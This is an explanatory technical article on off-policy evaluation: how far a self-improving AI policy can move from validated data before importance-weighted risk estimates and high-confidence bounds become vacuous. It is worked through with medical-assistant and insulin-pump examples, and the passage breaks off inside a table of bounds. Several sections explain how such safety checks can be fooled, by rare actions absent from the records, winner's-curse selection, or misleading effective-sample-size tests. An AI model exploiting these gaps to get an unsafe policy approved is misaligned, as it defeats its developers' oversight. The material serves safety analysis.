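# How far an optimizing agent can move from validated data before statistical safety guarantees become vacuous

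## Judging a new policy with data from an old one

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. People use it when trying the new rule would be slow, expensive or dangerous, for instance when the rule assigns treatments to patients or refugees to cities.

An AI agent that improves itself raises the same problem. Its developers have observed its current behaviour and accept the harm it causes. An improved version must behave differently, and nobody has observed that version yet. The developers can release it and measure the harm, or they can estimate the harm from records of the current version. Estimating is safer, but the records become less informative as the new version's behaviour moves further from the old. At some distance they support no useful conclusion, and a good deal of mathematics and some experiments address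 where that distance lies.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answers medical questions and should be as helpful as possible without making false claims. Suppose its developers have checked 1,000 of its answers and found 10 harmful ones, a measured risk of 1%, and will tolerate a risk of up to 5%. They have also trained a more helpful version, which has never answered a patient's question.

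A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation x is a patient's question and the action a is an answer. The current assistant is the safe policy, π₀, and the untested assistant is the new policy, π. The loss ℓ(x, a) is the harm of one answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the risk R of a policy is its average loss. The 1,000 checked answers are the calibration data, which the developers keep out of training so they can measure risk with it.

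### The reweighting identity

If the safe policy gives a certain answer with probability 0.2 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.4, that answer will turn up twice as often after the change. Each recorded instance of it should therefore count double. The factor of two is the likelihood ratio, or weight: w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x). With p(x) for the probability of a question, the general rule takes two lines:

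R(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) ℓ(x, a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · ℓ(x, a) = the average of w · ℓ under the safe policy.

The second line multiplies and divides by π₀(a|x), which changes nothing wherever π₀(a|x) is above zero. This turns an average over the new policy's answers, which nobody has seen, into an average over the old policy's answers, of which the developers have 1,000. They multiply each recorded loss by its weight and take the mean. Statisticians call this importance sampling or inverse propensity weighting. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions with fresh calibration data equals the true risk.

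Four observations are enough to do the calculation by hand. For each of four questions, the table lists the probabilities of the answer the assistant gave.

| Answer | Probability under safe policy | Probability under new policy | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |

The safe policy's measured risk is 1/4. The estimate for the new policy is higher, at (0.5·0 + 0.5·0 + 1·0 + 2·1) / 4 = 0.5, because the one harmful answer is of a kind that the new policy prefers. If answer 1 had been the harmful one instead, the estimate would have been 0.5/4 = 0.125. The estimate therefore depends on whether the new policy makes the harmful answers more or less likely.

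The estimate also effectively depends on fewer observations than before, because answer 4 now carries half of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size (ESS), the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 4² / (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 4) = 16/5.5, or about 2.9, so the four weighted observations are worth roughly 2.9 ordinary ones. *Importance sampling*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Arizona, checks the formula with a simple case in which k of the weights equal 1, the others are zero, and the ESS is exactly k.

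The fall can be far steeper with larger samples. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) estimates the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days, which happened in only 2 of 10,000 plain simulations. To make overruns common, Owen multiplied every task's average duration by four in the simulation, then reweighted the results to match the original durations. The 10,000 draws had an ESS of 4.9, and a single draw held 43% of the weight, a condition called weight degeneracy.

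Likelihood ratios can become very large for language models because an answer consists of many words chosen in sequence, and the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the ratios for each word. If the new policy gives each word in a 200-word answer 1.02 times the probability that the safe policy does, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.02 to the power of 200, or about 52.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

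Each weight applies to a single answer, so researchers use a few standard summaries to describe how far apart two whole policies are. Suppose the safe assistant refers the patient to a doctor 90% of the time and gives direct advice 10% of the time, while a bolder new version refers 60% of the time and advises 40%. The weight of a referral is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the weight of advice is 0.4/0.1, or 4. The largest weight, W, is 4.

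The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the weight, averaged under the new policy. For the bolder assistant, it is 0.6 · ln 0.67 + 0.4 · ln 4, or about 0.31.

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the weight under the safe policy. Weights always average 1 under that policy, so the variance here is 0.9 · (0.67 − 1)² + 0.1 · (4 − 1)² = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The ESS is about n divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives this approximation and criticises it as loose. By this formula, a thousand calibration points, of which 900 are referrals and 100 are advice, have an ESS of 500.

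Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. Here the event is "the assistant gives advice", and the difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

These measures can differ widely on how large the same change is. Suppose a second new version differs from the safe assistant only in how often it names a drug dose, which it does in one answer out of 100 instead of one out of 10,000. Total variation is only 0.0099, and KL divergence is 0.036, about a ninth of the figure for the bolder assistant. But chi-squared is 0.98, almost the same as for the bolder assistant, because the weight of 100 is squared, which offsets the rarity of the action.

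For the reweighted estimate, chi-squared gives the better warning. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 calibration answers contain no dose. In that case, the developers see 1,000 nearly equal weights, an ESS of 1,000 and an estimated risk of about 1%. If exactly one dose turns up, it has a weight of 100, and the ESS drops to 108. If every dose the assistant names is harmful, the estimate then rises to about 11%, while the true risk of the new policy is 2%. The estimate is unbiased, but in this example it is almost never close to the true risk.

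### Two bounds that need no reweighting

The identity also yields two inequalities, which use only the old policy's risk and one number for the distance between the old and new policies. They hold for any policies and any loss between 0 and 1.

The first replaces every weight by the largest one. Since the new risk is the average of w · ℓ under the safe policy, and w never exceeds W,

R(π) ≤ W · R(π₀).

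For the second, subtract one risk from the other. The difference is the sum of (π − π₀) · ℓ over all questions and answers, each question counted with its probability. No loss is above 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total probability that the new policy adds to some answers by taking it from others. That amount is the total variation:

|R(π) − R(π₀)| ≤ TV(π, π₀).

With an old risk of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, any policy with W up to 5 meets the tolerance under the first bound, and any policy within a total variation of 0.04 meets it under the second. The example of the two assistants shows that neither bound is better in general.

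| | Bolder assistant | Dose-naming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the action's probability | 10% to 40% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Largest weight W | 4 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 0.31 | 0.036 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.0099 |
| Risk bound from W | 4% | 100% |
| Risk bound from total variation | 31% | 1.99% |

The bolder assistant passes only on the first bound, and the dose-naming assistant passes only on the second. In both passing cases, the true risk could equal or nearly equal the bound. The bolder assistant's risk would be 4% if all 10 harmful answers were direct advice and 0.67% if they were all referrals, but the bound is 4% either way. Reweighting is worth doing because it uses the individual records and so can distinguish these two situations.

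Prinster and colleagues note that a cap on the likelihood ratio also limits the KL divergence and related distances. If the ratio never exceeds W, the KL divergence is at most ln W and the chi-squared divergence is at most W − 1. The converse fails, because the KL divergence can be small even when the ratio is enormous for some rare action.

### What a guarantee can fail to do

For the dose-naming assistant, W gives a risk bound of 100%. This bound is vacuous because it is true of every policy. A vacuous guarantee is still correct, which distinguishes it from a false one. If the developers announce a risk of at most 5% and the policy harms 20% of patients, their guarantee is false because an assumption didn't hold, someone made a mistake, or the calibration data were unrepresentative by chance.

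Conformal methods illustrate the difference between a vacuous bound and a wrong one. They set a threshold from calibration data, with a guarantee that holds at any sample size and without a model of the data. In their original use, they output a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that a procedure that always returns every possible answer meets this guarantee but is uninformative. As a policy moves away from its calibration data, a sound method's bounds should become similarly uninformative, while an unsound method keeps producing tight bounds that are wrong. The second outcome is much worse, because developers can at least see from a vacuous bound that they have run out of evidence.

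The 31% bound on the bolder assistant is not strictly vacuous, since it rules out a risk of 50%, but it doesn't help someone who tolerates a risk of at most 5%.

A marginal guarantee keeps the risk at or below α on average over both new cases and the calibration samples that the developers might have drawn. With the sample they did draw, the risk may be higher or lower than that average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) calculates the size of this effect for prediction sets with a 90% target. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration points, the coverage that a user actually gets is typically between 88% and 92%. For a 5% error target and the same number of points, the same theory gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points in the error rate across calibration samples. If reweighting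 leaves an effective sample of 50, a rough calculation with 50 in place of 1,000 gives a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is more than half of the 5% tolerance.

A high-confidence guarantee deals with this by allowing only a small probability δ that the calibration sample leads to a risk above α. Ten harmful answers in 1,000 are compatible with a true risk above 1%, and an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 1.7%. Four times 1.7% is 6.8%, so the bolder assistant now fails, although it passed on the measured 1%. The guarantee lowers the largest weight the developers can accept from 5 to about 2.9.

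Neither kind limits the risk for each patient. If 100 of the 1,000 questions came from parents of small children and all 10 harmful answers went to them, the average risk is still 1%, but the risk for that group is 10%.

### The shift that an agent causes itself

Most changes between old data and new conditions come from outside. For example, a hospital's patients grow older or a new disease arrives, and nobody can write down the likelihood ratio. Prinster and colleagues build their method on the fact that an agent changing its own policy can compute exactly how likely each candidate policy is to take an action, even though it cannot predict how the world will respond. The weights are therefore available before anyone deploys a candidate policy.

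Training usually produces many candidate policies, and the agent, or whoever trains it, chooses among them. The natural procedure is to estimate each candidate's risk from the calibration data and deploy the most ambitious one that still looks safe. This favours candidates whose estimated risk happens to be lower than their true risk.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In the paper of that name, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if people take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) is also 0.85. The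 effect shrinks when one option really is better than the others, though less quickly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment for options one unit apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

The smallest estimate in a list is never larger than any other, so on average it is no larger than the average of any one candidate's estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, that average is the candidate's true risk. The winner's estimate is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest true risk on the list, and the winner's own true risk is at least that lowest risk.

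Suppose that training the medical assistant yields 20 candidates, each with a true risk of 6%, above the 5% limit, and an effective sample size of 250. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates would average 3.2%, and at least one candidate would almost certainly appear to meet the limit. But the errors are correlated, because all the estimates use the same 1,000 answers, and this reduces the effect without removing it. Candidates further from the safe policy have lower effective sample sizes, so their estimates are noisier and the winner's curse is larger.

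*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) states that reweighting is unbiased if the old policy's action probabilities are known and the candidate is statistically independent of the data used to evaluate it. An optimizer that never sees the test set's outcomes satisfies the second condition, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes. But this protects only one finished candidate. If the developers use the held-out outcomes to choose among several candidates, or to decide how far one of them may go, those outcomes become part of the optimization. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple case as an exercise, in which a user calibrates two prediction models on the same data, keeps the one with the lower error on those data, and loses the coverage guarantee that each model had separately.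 The developers can test the final choice on a second held-out sample, or use a procedure that makes the choice part of the calibration, such as Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control.

An alternative to reweighting is to train a model that predicts the harm of any answer and to average its predictions over the new policy's behaviour. This avoids large weights but loses the protection that reweighting provides, because optimization favours actions that the model wrongly rates as good. Bastani and colleagues tested the approach on a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The model-based method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that splitting the data does not reliably prevent such errors, even with an accurate model and randomly assigned historical data. Of the 55 papers that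 they surveyed in the journal *Management Science*, all but two had evaluated their policies in this way. This is understandable, because reweighting has a very high variance when there are many possible actions. Model-based evaluation is still a poor choice where safety is concerned, because a confidence interval does not show the model's bias, as it would the variance from reweighting.

### What reweighting takes for granted

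The identity divides by π₀(a|x), so the safe policy must give some probability to everything the new policy might do, a condition called overlap. If 3% of the new assistant's answers take a form that the old one never produced, the calibration data contains no such answers and the estimate leaves them out. The true risk can then be 3 percentage points higher than the estimate's average, and collecting more answers from the old assistant will not close the gap. The extreme case is an old assistant that always gives its single most probable answer, because it leaves no records of any alternative. Overlap in the mathematical sense is also a weak condition, which even the dose-naming assistant satisfied.

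The ratios must also be known. In hospital records they usually are not, because doctors don't write down the probability that they would have prescribed something else. An analyst has to estimate those probabilities. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) explains that this makes the extent of overlap uncertain, and that the estimate also relies on the assumption that no hidden factors influenced both treatment and outcome, which no test on the data can confirm. A software agent can avoid most of these problems by logging its probabilities as it acts, but the logged probabilities must describe the whole system in use, including any filter that blocks or rewrites the model's answers.

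Finally, the environment must stay the same. The weights correct for a change in how the assistant answers a given question, but both lines of the derivation use the same distribution of questions, p(x). If patients discover that the new assistant names doses and begin to ask for them, that distribution changes, and no ratio of action probabilities accounts for the change. Prinster and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest monitoring incoming cases and recalibrating if they start to change.

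## Theory on how many samples reweighting needs

Even when all the conditions for reweighting hold, a single estimate can be far off, as in the dose-naming assistant example. The number of records the developers need depends on how far the new policy has moved. Statisticians have two main formulas for this number, one using the chi-squared divergence and the other the KL divergence. For some pairs of policies, the first gives a few million records and the second a few thousand.

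### Where the effective sample size comes from

The ESS formula is easiest to derive when the weights are fixed numbers. Take n independent losses, each with variance σ², and form their weighted average, Σwℓ / Σw. Its variance is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the ESS. Now divide the top and bottom by n². The top becomes the square of the average weight, which tends to 1 in a large sample from the safe policy. The bottom becomes the average squared weight divided by n, and the average squared weight (the second moment) tends to one plus the variance of the weights. Hence

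ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

Leslie Kish used the first formula in survey statistics in the 1960s, for samples in which some respondents count more than others. Augustine Kong derived the second for importance sampling in a 1992 technical report, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to missing data two years later. In 1995 Liu and Chen reached the same result from the coefficient of variation of the weights. Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications have used it since.

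In importance sampling, however, the weights aren't fixed. An answer's weight and its loss both depend on the answer, so they may be correlated. Kong's derivation handles this with two Taylor expansions and drops a remainder, the average of (w − w̄)(ℓ − R)² under the new policy, where w̄ is the average weight under that policy. The remainder is large when answers with unusual weights also have unusual losses, and Kong, Liu and Wong admitted they couldn't guarantee it was negligible.

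The bolder assistant's 1,000 records have an ESS of 500 wherever the harm lies, because the ESS formula does not include losses. The exact variance depends on where the harm lies. If all the harm is in direct advice, each harmful answer has a weight of 4, and the records are as informative as about 240 direct observations of the new policy. If all the harm is in referrals, they are as informative as about 1,500, which is more than the developers collected, because the old policy makes harmful referrals more often than the new one and so gives more chances to observe them.

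Elvira and colleagues list other failures. The measured ESS always lies between 1 and n, but the true value can be zero (when the variance is infinite) or above n. In one simulation, they estimated the target's mean with 4, 16 or 256 samples from a bell curve shifted by up to three standard deviations from the target. The formula overstated the true ESS in all cases, and the error grew with the shift. When they used a curve of the wrong width instead, the formula sometimes understated the true ESS, so a low measured ESS doesn't prove that an estimate is bad either.

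In the simplest example, there is no shift, so every weight is 1 and the ESS is n, whatever the developers want to measure. But if an assistant causes a certain harm once in 100,000 answers, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 records contain no instance of it.

### A policy that moves by d standard deviations

Suppose that an insulin pump chooses doses at random from a bell curve around the patient's usual dose, with a standard deviation of one unit. A new policy keeps the spread but raises the average by d units. If a is the distance from the usual dose, dividing one density by the other gives

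w(a) = exp(d·a − d²/2).

When a follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of exp(c·a) is exp(c²/2). Setting c = 2d gives an average squared weight under the safe policy of exp(−d²) · exp(2d²), so 1 + χ² = exp(d²). Under the new policy, a averages d, so the KL divergence is d·d − d²/2 = d²/2.

| Shift d | 1 + χ² | ESS of 1,000 records by the formula | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
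| 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 | 7.4 |
| 2.63 | about 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.12 | 90 |
| 3.72 | about 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

Moving one standard deviation from the validated data reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds. Moving two removes nearly all of it, and at 2.63 standard deviations the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of one.

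More data extends this range very slowly. The ESS falls to 1 at a shift of √(ln n) standard deviations, which is 2.63 for a thousand records, 3.03 for ten thousand and 3.72 for a million. Going from a thousand records to a million therefore adds only about one standard deviation. For a policy of this kind, developers who want to move further would do much better to collect data from an intermediate policy than to keep recording the old one.

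### A threshold at the exponential of the KL divergence

The last column of the table comes from a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. Write L for the KL divergence. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem has two halves:

- With n = exp(L + t) records, the average absolute error of the estimate is at most e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(ln w > L + t/2).
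- With n = exp(L − t) records, the probability that the average weight reaches even 1/2 is at most e^(−t/2) + 2·P(ln w ≤ L − t/2).

Both probabilities P on the right refer to answers from the new policy. They are small when ln w is concentrated, meaning that it usually stays close to its average, L. In that case, roughly exp(L) records are necessary and sufficient.

The necessity half of the result has a short proof. Weights average 1 under the safe policy, so a weight exceeds v with probability at most 1/v. Let v = exp(L − t/2). The probability that any of the n records has a weight above v is then at most n/v = e^(−t/2). But if ln w is concentrated, nearly everything the new policy does has a weight above v. The sample is therefore very likely to miss most of the new policy's behaviour, and its average weight will be well below the correct value of 1.

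The proof of sufficiency ignores all weights above exp(L + t/2), which discards little because of concentration. The remaining weights are bounded, so the variance of the estimate is below e^(−t/2) and its standard deviation is below e^(−t/4).

That error bound shrinks slowly, reaching 0.1 only at t = 9.2, when n is 10,000 times exp(L). Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best error bounds, and the true error is often much smaller. Still, reweighting fails with fewer than exp(L) samples, and a risk tolerance of 5% requires considerably more than exp(L).

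The threshold can also be spread over a wide range of sample sizes. For the insulin pump, ln w has a standard deviation of d under the new policy. At d = 3, exp(L) is 90 records, and going one standard deviation below or above L changes that to 4.5 or 1,800.

When a sample is too small, the estimated risk usually comes out too low, because the missing answers are the ones with large weights and any harm they do is missing too. The estimate is still unbiased because a few samples contain an enormous weight and overestimate the risk. Developers with only one sample should therefore expect it to make the new policy look safer than it is.

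### Why the variance can demand far more

Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two criteria on a binomial distribution, which counts successes in N independent trials. For an answer made of 100 yes-or-no choices, the safe policy might say yes to each with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is then 100 · (0.7·ln 1.4 + 0.3·ln 0.6), or 8.2, and its exponential is about 3,700. The average squared weight is (0.49/0.5 + 0.09/0.5)¹⁰⁰ = 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. Doubling the number of choices to 200 squares both figures, to about 14 million and 8 trillion.

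The insulin pump example shows why. Most doses under the new policy lie near d, and those doses largely determine the average of the weights. The average of the squared weights depends mostly on doses near 2d, which are rare even under the new policy. For d = 2, a sample of 1,000 doses from the old policy will contain about 23 above 2, but has only a 3% chance of containing any above 4. The few samples that do contain such a dose can have enormous errors, which inflate the variance. A typical sample contains none and gives a better estimate than the variance suggests.

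Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives both criteria from one argument. A weighting of n records is furthest from equal weights when one record has all the weight. Its KL divergence from equal weights is then ln n, and its chi-squared divergence is n − 1. If the new policy is further than that from the safe one, the records don't hold enough information to represent it. Reweighting therefore requires n ≥ exp(KL) under KL divergence and n ≥ 1 + χ² under chi-squared divergence, up to small error terms. The same argument gives almost no constraint for total variation, which never exceeds 1 however far apart the policies are.

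KL is never larger than ln(1 + χ²), so the chi-squared condition is stricter whenever chi-squared is finite. But if the insulin pump keeps its average dose and doubles the variance, chi-squared is infinite, even though exp(KL) is only 1.2. Sanz-Alonso recommends the KL condition for such cases and proposes a matching ESS, which is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal ones. For the four answers in the first worked example, this ESS is 3.4, compared with 2.9 from the usual formula.

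Exp(KL) indicates when a typical sample starts to give a reasonable estimate, while chi-squared determines the average squared error of the weights over all samples, including the very unlucky ones. A guarantee has to cover those unlucky samples, so high-confidence bounds usually start from the variance or the largest weight. The KL figure is therefore best read as an optimistic limit on how far the developers can go.

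### When the harm is rare

A small absolute error doesn't make an estimate reliable when the risk itself is small. For example, estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 as zero is off by only 0.0001. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of the theorem for this case that bounds relative error. It uses the new policy's behaviour restricted to the rare event instead of the whole new policy.

For the dose-naming assistant, the whole-policy KL divergence is 0.036, and its exponential suggests that one record is enough. But the safe policy names a dose only once in 10,000 answers. The KL divergence restricted to those answers is therefore ln 10,000, and the developers need about 10,000 records to estimate how often the new assistant names a dose. The one-record estimate is misleading because ln w is not concentrated. It is near zero for 99% of the new assistant's answers and 4.6 for the rest.

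*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL and variance criteria for rare events in systems driven by weak random noise. The standard method for sampling such events moves the centre of the sampling distribution to the most likely way for the event to happen. Both criteria then require a sample size that grows like 1/√ε as the noise level ε shrinks. When the tolerated relative error is one, the KL criterion requires at most 74% as many samples as the variance criterion. The difference widens as the boundary of the event curves towards the system's normal state, and at a certain curvature the variance criterion requires an infinite sample while the KL criterion requires a finite one.

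These two figures agree closely, whereas those in the binomial example differ by a factor of 750. Much of this contrast comes from the spread of ln w. In the bell-curve example, the chi-squared figure exceeds the KL figure by a factor of exp(d²/2), where d² is the variance of ln w. Li and colleagues show that this variance approaches a constant in their problem as the noise shrinks, but in the binomial example it grows with the number of choices. Developers can therefore expect the two criteria to disagree badly when ln w varies widely from answer to answer.

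### How small changes add up over a long sequence

The weight of a long sequence is the product of its step ratios. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight is also a product over the steps, while the KL divergence is a sum over them.

Suppose a language model chooses between two equally likely words at each step, and the new policy shifts the odds to 55:45. The average squared weight per step is 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01, so each step reduces the ESS by about 1%. After 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With 1,000 recorded answers, the ESS falls to 1 after 694 steps. The KL criterion requires only about 150 records for the full 1,000-step sequence, because each step adds 0.005 to the KL divergence, for a total of 5.0. The largest possible weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, which makes the simple risk bound from W useless.

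*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth in reinforcement learning the "curse of horizon". Some remedies reduce the growth but do not eliminate it. One weights the loss at each step only by the ratios up to that step, so later ratios don't affect the weights on earlier losses. Another divides by the sum of the weights.

Their own remedy drops the product. They illustrate it with an agent that walks around a circle of states. Suppose the old policy goes clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new one goes anticlockwise with probability 0.6. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight is about 5 million. But in the long run both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so if the loss depends only on the current state and action, a single step's ratio is enough. The average squared weight is then 1.17 for a walk of any length.

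In general the two policies visit states at different rates, and Liu and colleagues have to estimate the ratio of those rates from the data, which brings back some of the modelling error that reweighting was supposed to avoid. Their method also helps only if different paths lead to the same states. In text generation the state is everything written so far, and only one path leads to it. The ratio of visiting rates is then the same product of step ratios as before, so the method doesn't help with a language model unless someone finds a shorter description of the state that still predicts the harm.

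Weather forecasters met the same problem with particle filters. A particle filter tracks a changing system with a large set of guesses about its state, and reweights each guess by how well it fits the latest observations. The state may have millions of components, each contributing a factor to the weight, much as each word does in an answer. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the number of guesses grows more slowly than exponentially in the cube root of the dimension, a single guess ends up with practically all the weight as the dimension rises. *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering* (Snyder and colleagues, 2008) found that a filter needs at least 10¹¹ guesses for a simple system with 200 independent components.

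Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) showed in *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that the weights in a particle filter degenerate over time, and sooner in higher dimensions.

Particle filters can copy the guesses with large weights, delete those with small ones, and let the copies develop separately. This remedy isn't available to developers with a fixed set of records, because copying a recorded answer adds no information about harm. Elvira and colleagues point out that copying still raises the measured ESS back to n, even if all n records are copies of the same answer.

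Sanz-Alonso stresses that reweighting fails because the two distributions are far apart, which tends to happen in high dimensions but doesn't have to. If the new policy shifts the odds at only 10 of the 1,000 words, the other 990 ratios are exactly 1 and the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ from 100,000 simulated paths, each driven by 4,000 random numbers. This worked because they placed their sampling distribution at the event, whereas the developers' records come from running the safe policy. The developers can still control how many decisions the new policy changes, and by how much.

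### Large weights that the sample missed

All these divergences describe the true distribution of weights, but developers who calculate an ESS from their records see only the weights in that sample. At a shift of d = 3, the formula n/(1 + χ²) gives 0.12 for 1,000 records. In a typical sample of that size, the largest dose is about 3.2 units above usual, and the measured ESS is about 10 by a rough calculation. The average weight is around 0.65 instead of 1, so about a third of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the records.

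Enormous samples can have the same problem. Sanz-Alonso tabulates the necessary sample sizes for shifted bell curves. For shifts of 3 and 3.5, the exact chi-squared divergence implies about 6,700 and 173,000 samples, but the table lists roughly 1,000 and 10,000. Sanz-Alonso estimated the divergence by simulation, with 100 million draws. For a shift of 3, the draws that matter most lie near 6, and values above 6 occur only about once in a billion draws, which probably explains the shortfall.

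Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that estimating the variance from the same data is unreliable for this reason. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below it, whatever the two policies are. The sample size in their proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows the problem only in principle. But they also simulated the binomial example with up to a million draws, and the estimated standard deviation was misleading there too.

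They suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this is below a threshold such as 1%. This test gave a correct warning in the binomial simulation, but they also describe a case where it fails. The safe policy chooses evenly among N actions, and the new policy gives just over half of its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly. With a million actions and 1,000 records, there is a 99.9% chance that the favoured action is absent from the records. All the recorded weights are then equal, so the ESS is at its maximum of 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%, which passes the test. The only visible sign of a problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and dividing by the sum of the weights removes it.

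Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, try to infer the missing weights from the observed ones. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper end of a distribution, to the largest weights (94 of them in a sample of 1,000). Its shape parameter, k, describes how slowly weights become rarer as they get larger. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the error of plain reweighting shrinks in proportion to n^(k−1). Halving the error takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, about ten times as much at k = 0.7 and about a thousand times as much at k = 0.9. Vehtari and colleagues therefore warn against any estimate with a fitted k above 0.7, or above 0.67 if there are only 1,000 records.

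The ESS doesn't account for weights larger than the largest one recorded. The Pareto fit uses the spacing of the large recorded weights to estimate how much larger the unrecorded ones may be. It therefore works for long sequences and bell-curve shifts, where the weights range gradually from moderately large to enormous. In these cases the weights may have a finite variance or even a maximum, but if the maximum is high enough, a sample of practical size looks the same as one from a distribution with infinite variance. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

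No such series of weights leads up to the dose-naming assistant's behaviour. If the records contain no dose, all the weights are equal, so there is nothing to fit, and their average is only 1% too low.

Chatterjee and Diaconis doubted that their theorem would be useful in practice, because people who use importance sampling usually know too little about the target to calculate a KL divergence. Developers who have both policies on a computer can estimate it. They can have the new assistant answer the 1,000 recorded questions without sending the answers to anyone, compute the ratio for each answer, and average the logs of the ratios. Nobody has to label an answer as harmful or harmless. About ten of the dose-naming assistant's answers would name a dose, each with a weight of 100. The developers would then know that the new assistant does something their records barely cover, but they would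 still have to find out whether it is harmful.

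## Theory on risk bounds that hold with high confidence

Developers can turn the reweighted estimate into a high-confidence upper limit on risk by adding a margin to it. The margin grows as the new policy moves away from the safe one. Once the margin alone exceeds the risk tolerance, they can't approve the policy even if every recorded answer was harmless.

### Margins for a weighted average

Each record contributes a weighted loss w · ℓ, which lies between 0 and W and averages R(π) under the safe policy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

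R(π) ≤ R̂ + W · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂ is the reweighted estimate. For the bolder assistant, with W = 4, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 15.5 percentage points. It is this wide because the inequality allows for as much variation as the range permits, whereas most real weighted losses are zero.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and W appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, observed that the variance of the weighted losses can't exceed the average squared weight, 1 + χ². This gives

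R(π) ≤ R̂ + √(2(1 + χ²) · ln(1/δ) / n) + 2W · ln(1/δ) / 3n.

The bolder assistant has 1 + χ² = 2, so the margin falls to 11.7 points. That is still far above a 5% tolerance, because the average squared weight does not depend on how rare harm is. Maurer and Pontil's 2009 "empirical Bernstein" bound instead uses the variance of the recorded weighted losses, but its last term is larger, at 7W · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

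The table shows these bounds for the bolder assistant's 1,000 records, 10 of which are harmful. The first row gives the result of the simplest method, which multiplies the exact binomial limit on the old risk by W.

| Upper limit on risk, δ = 0.05 | All harm in direct advice | All harm in referrals |
|---|---|---|
| W times the binomial limit | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Hoeffding | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Second-moment bound | 15.7% | 12.4% |
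| Empirical Bernstein | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| Reweighted estimate, no margin | 4% | 0.67% |

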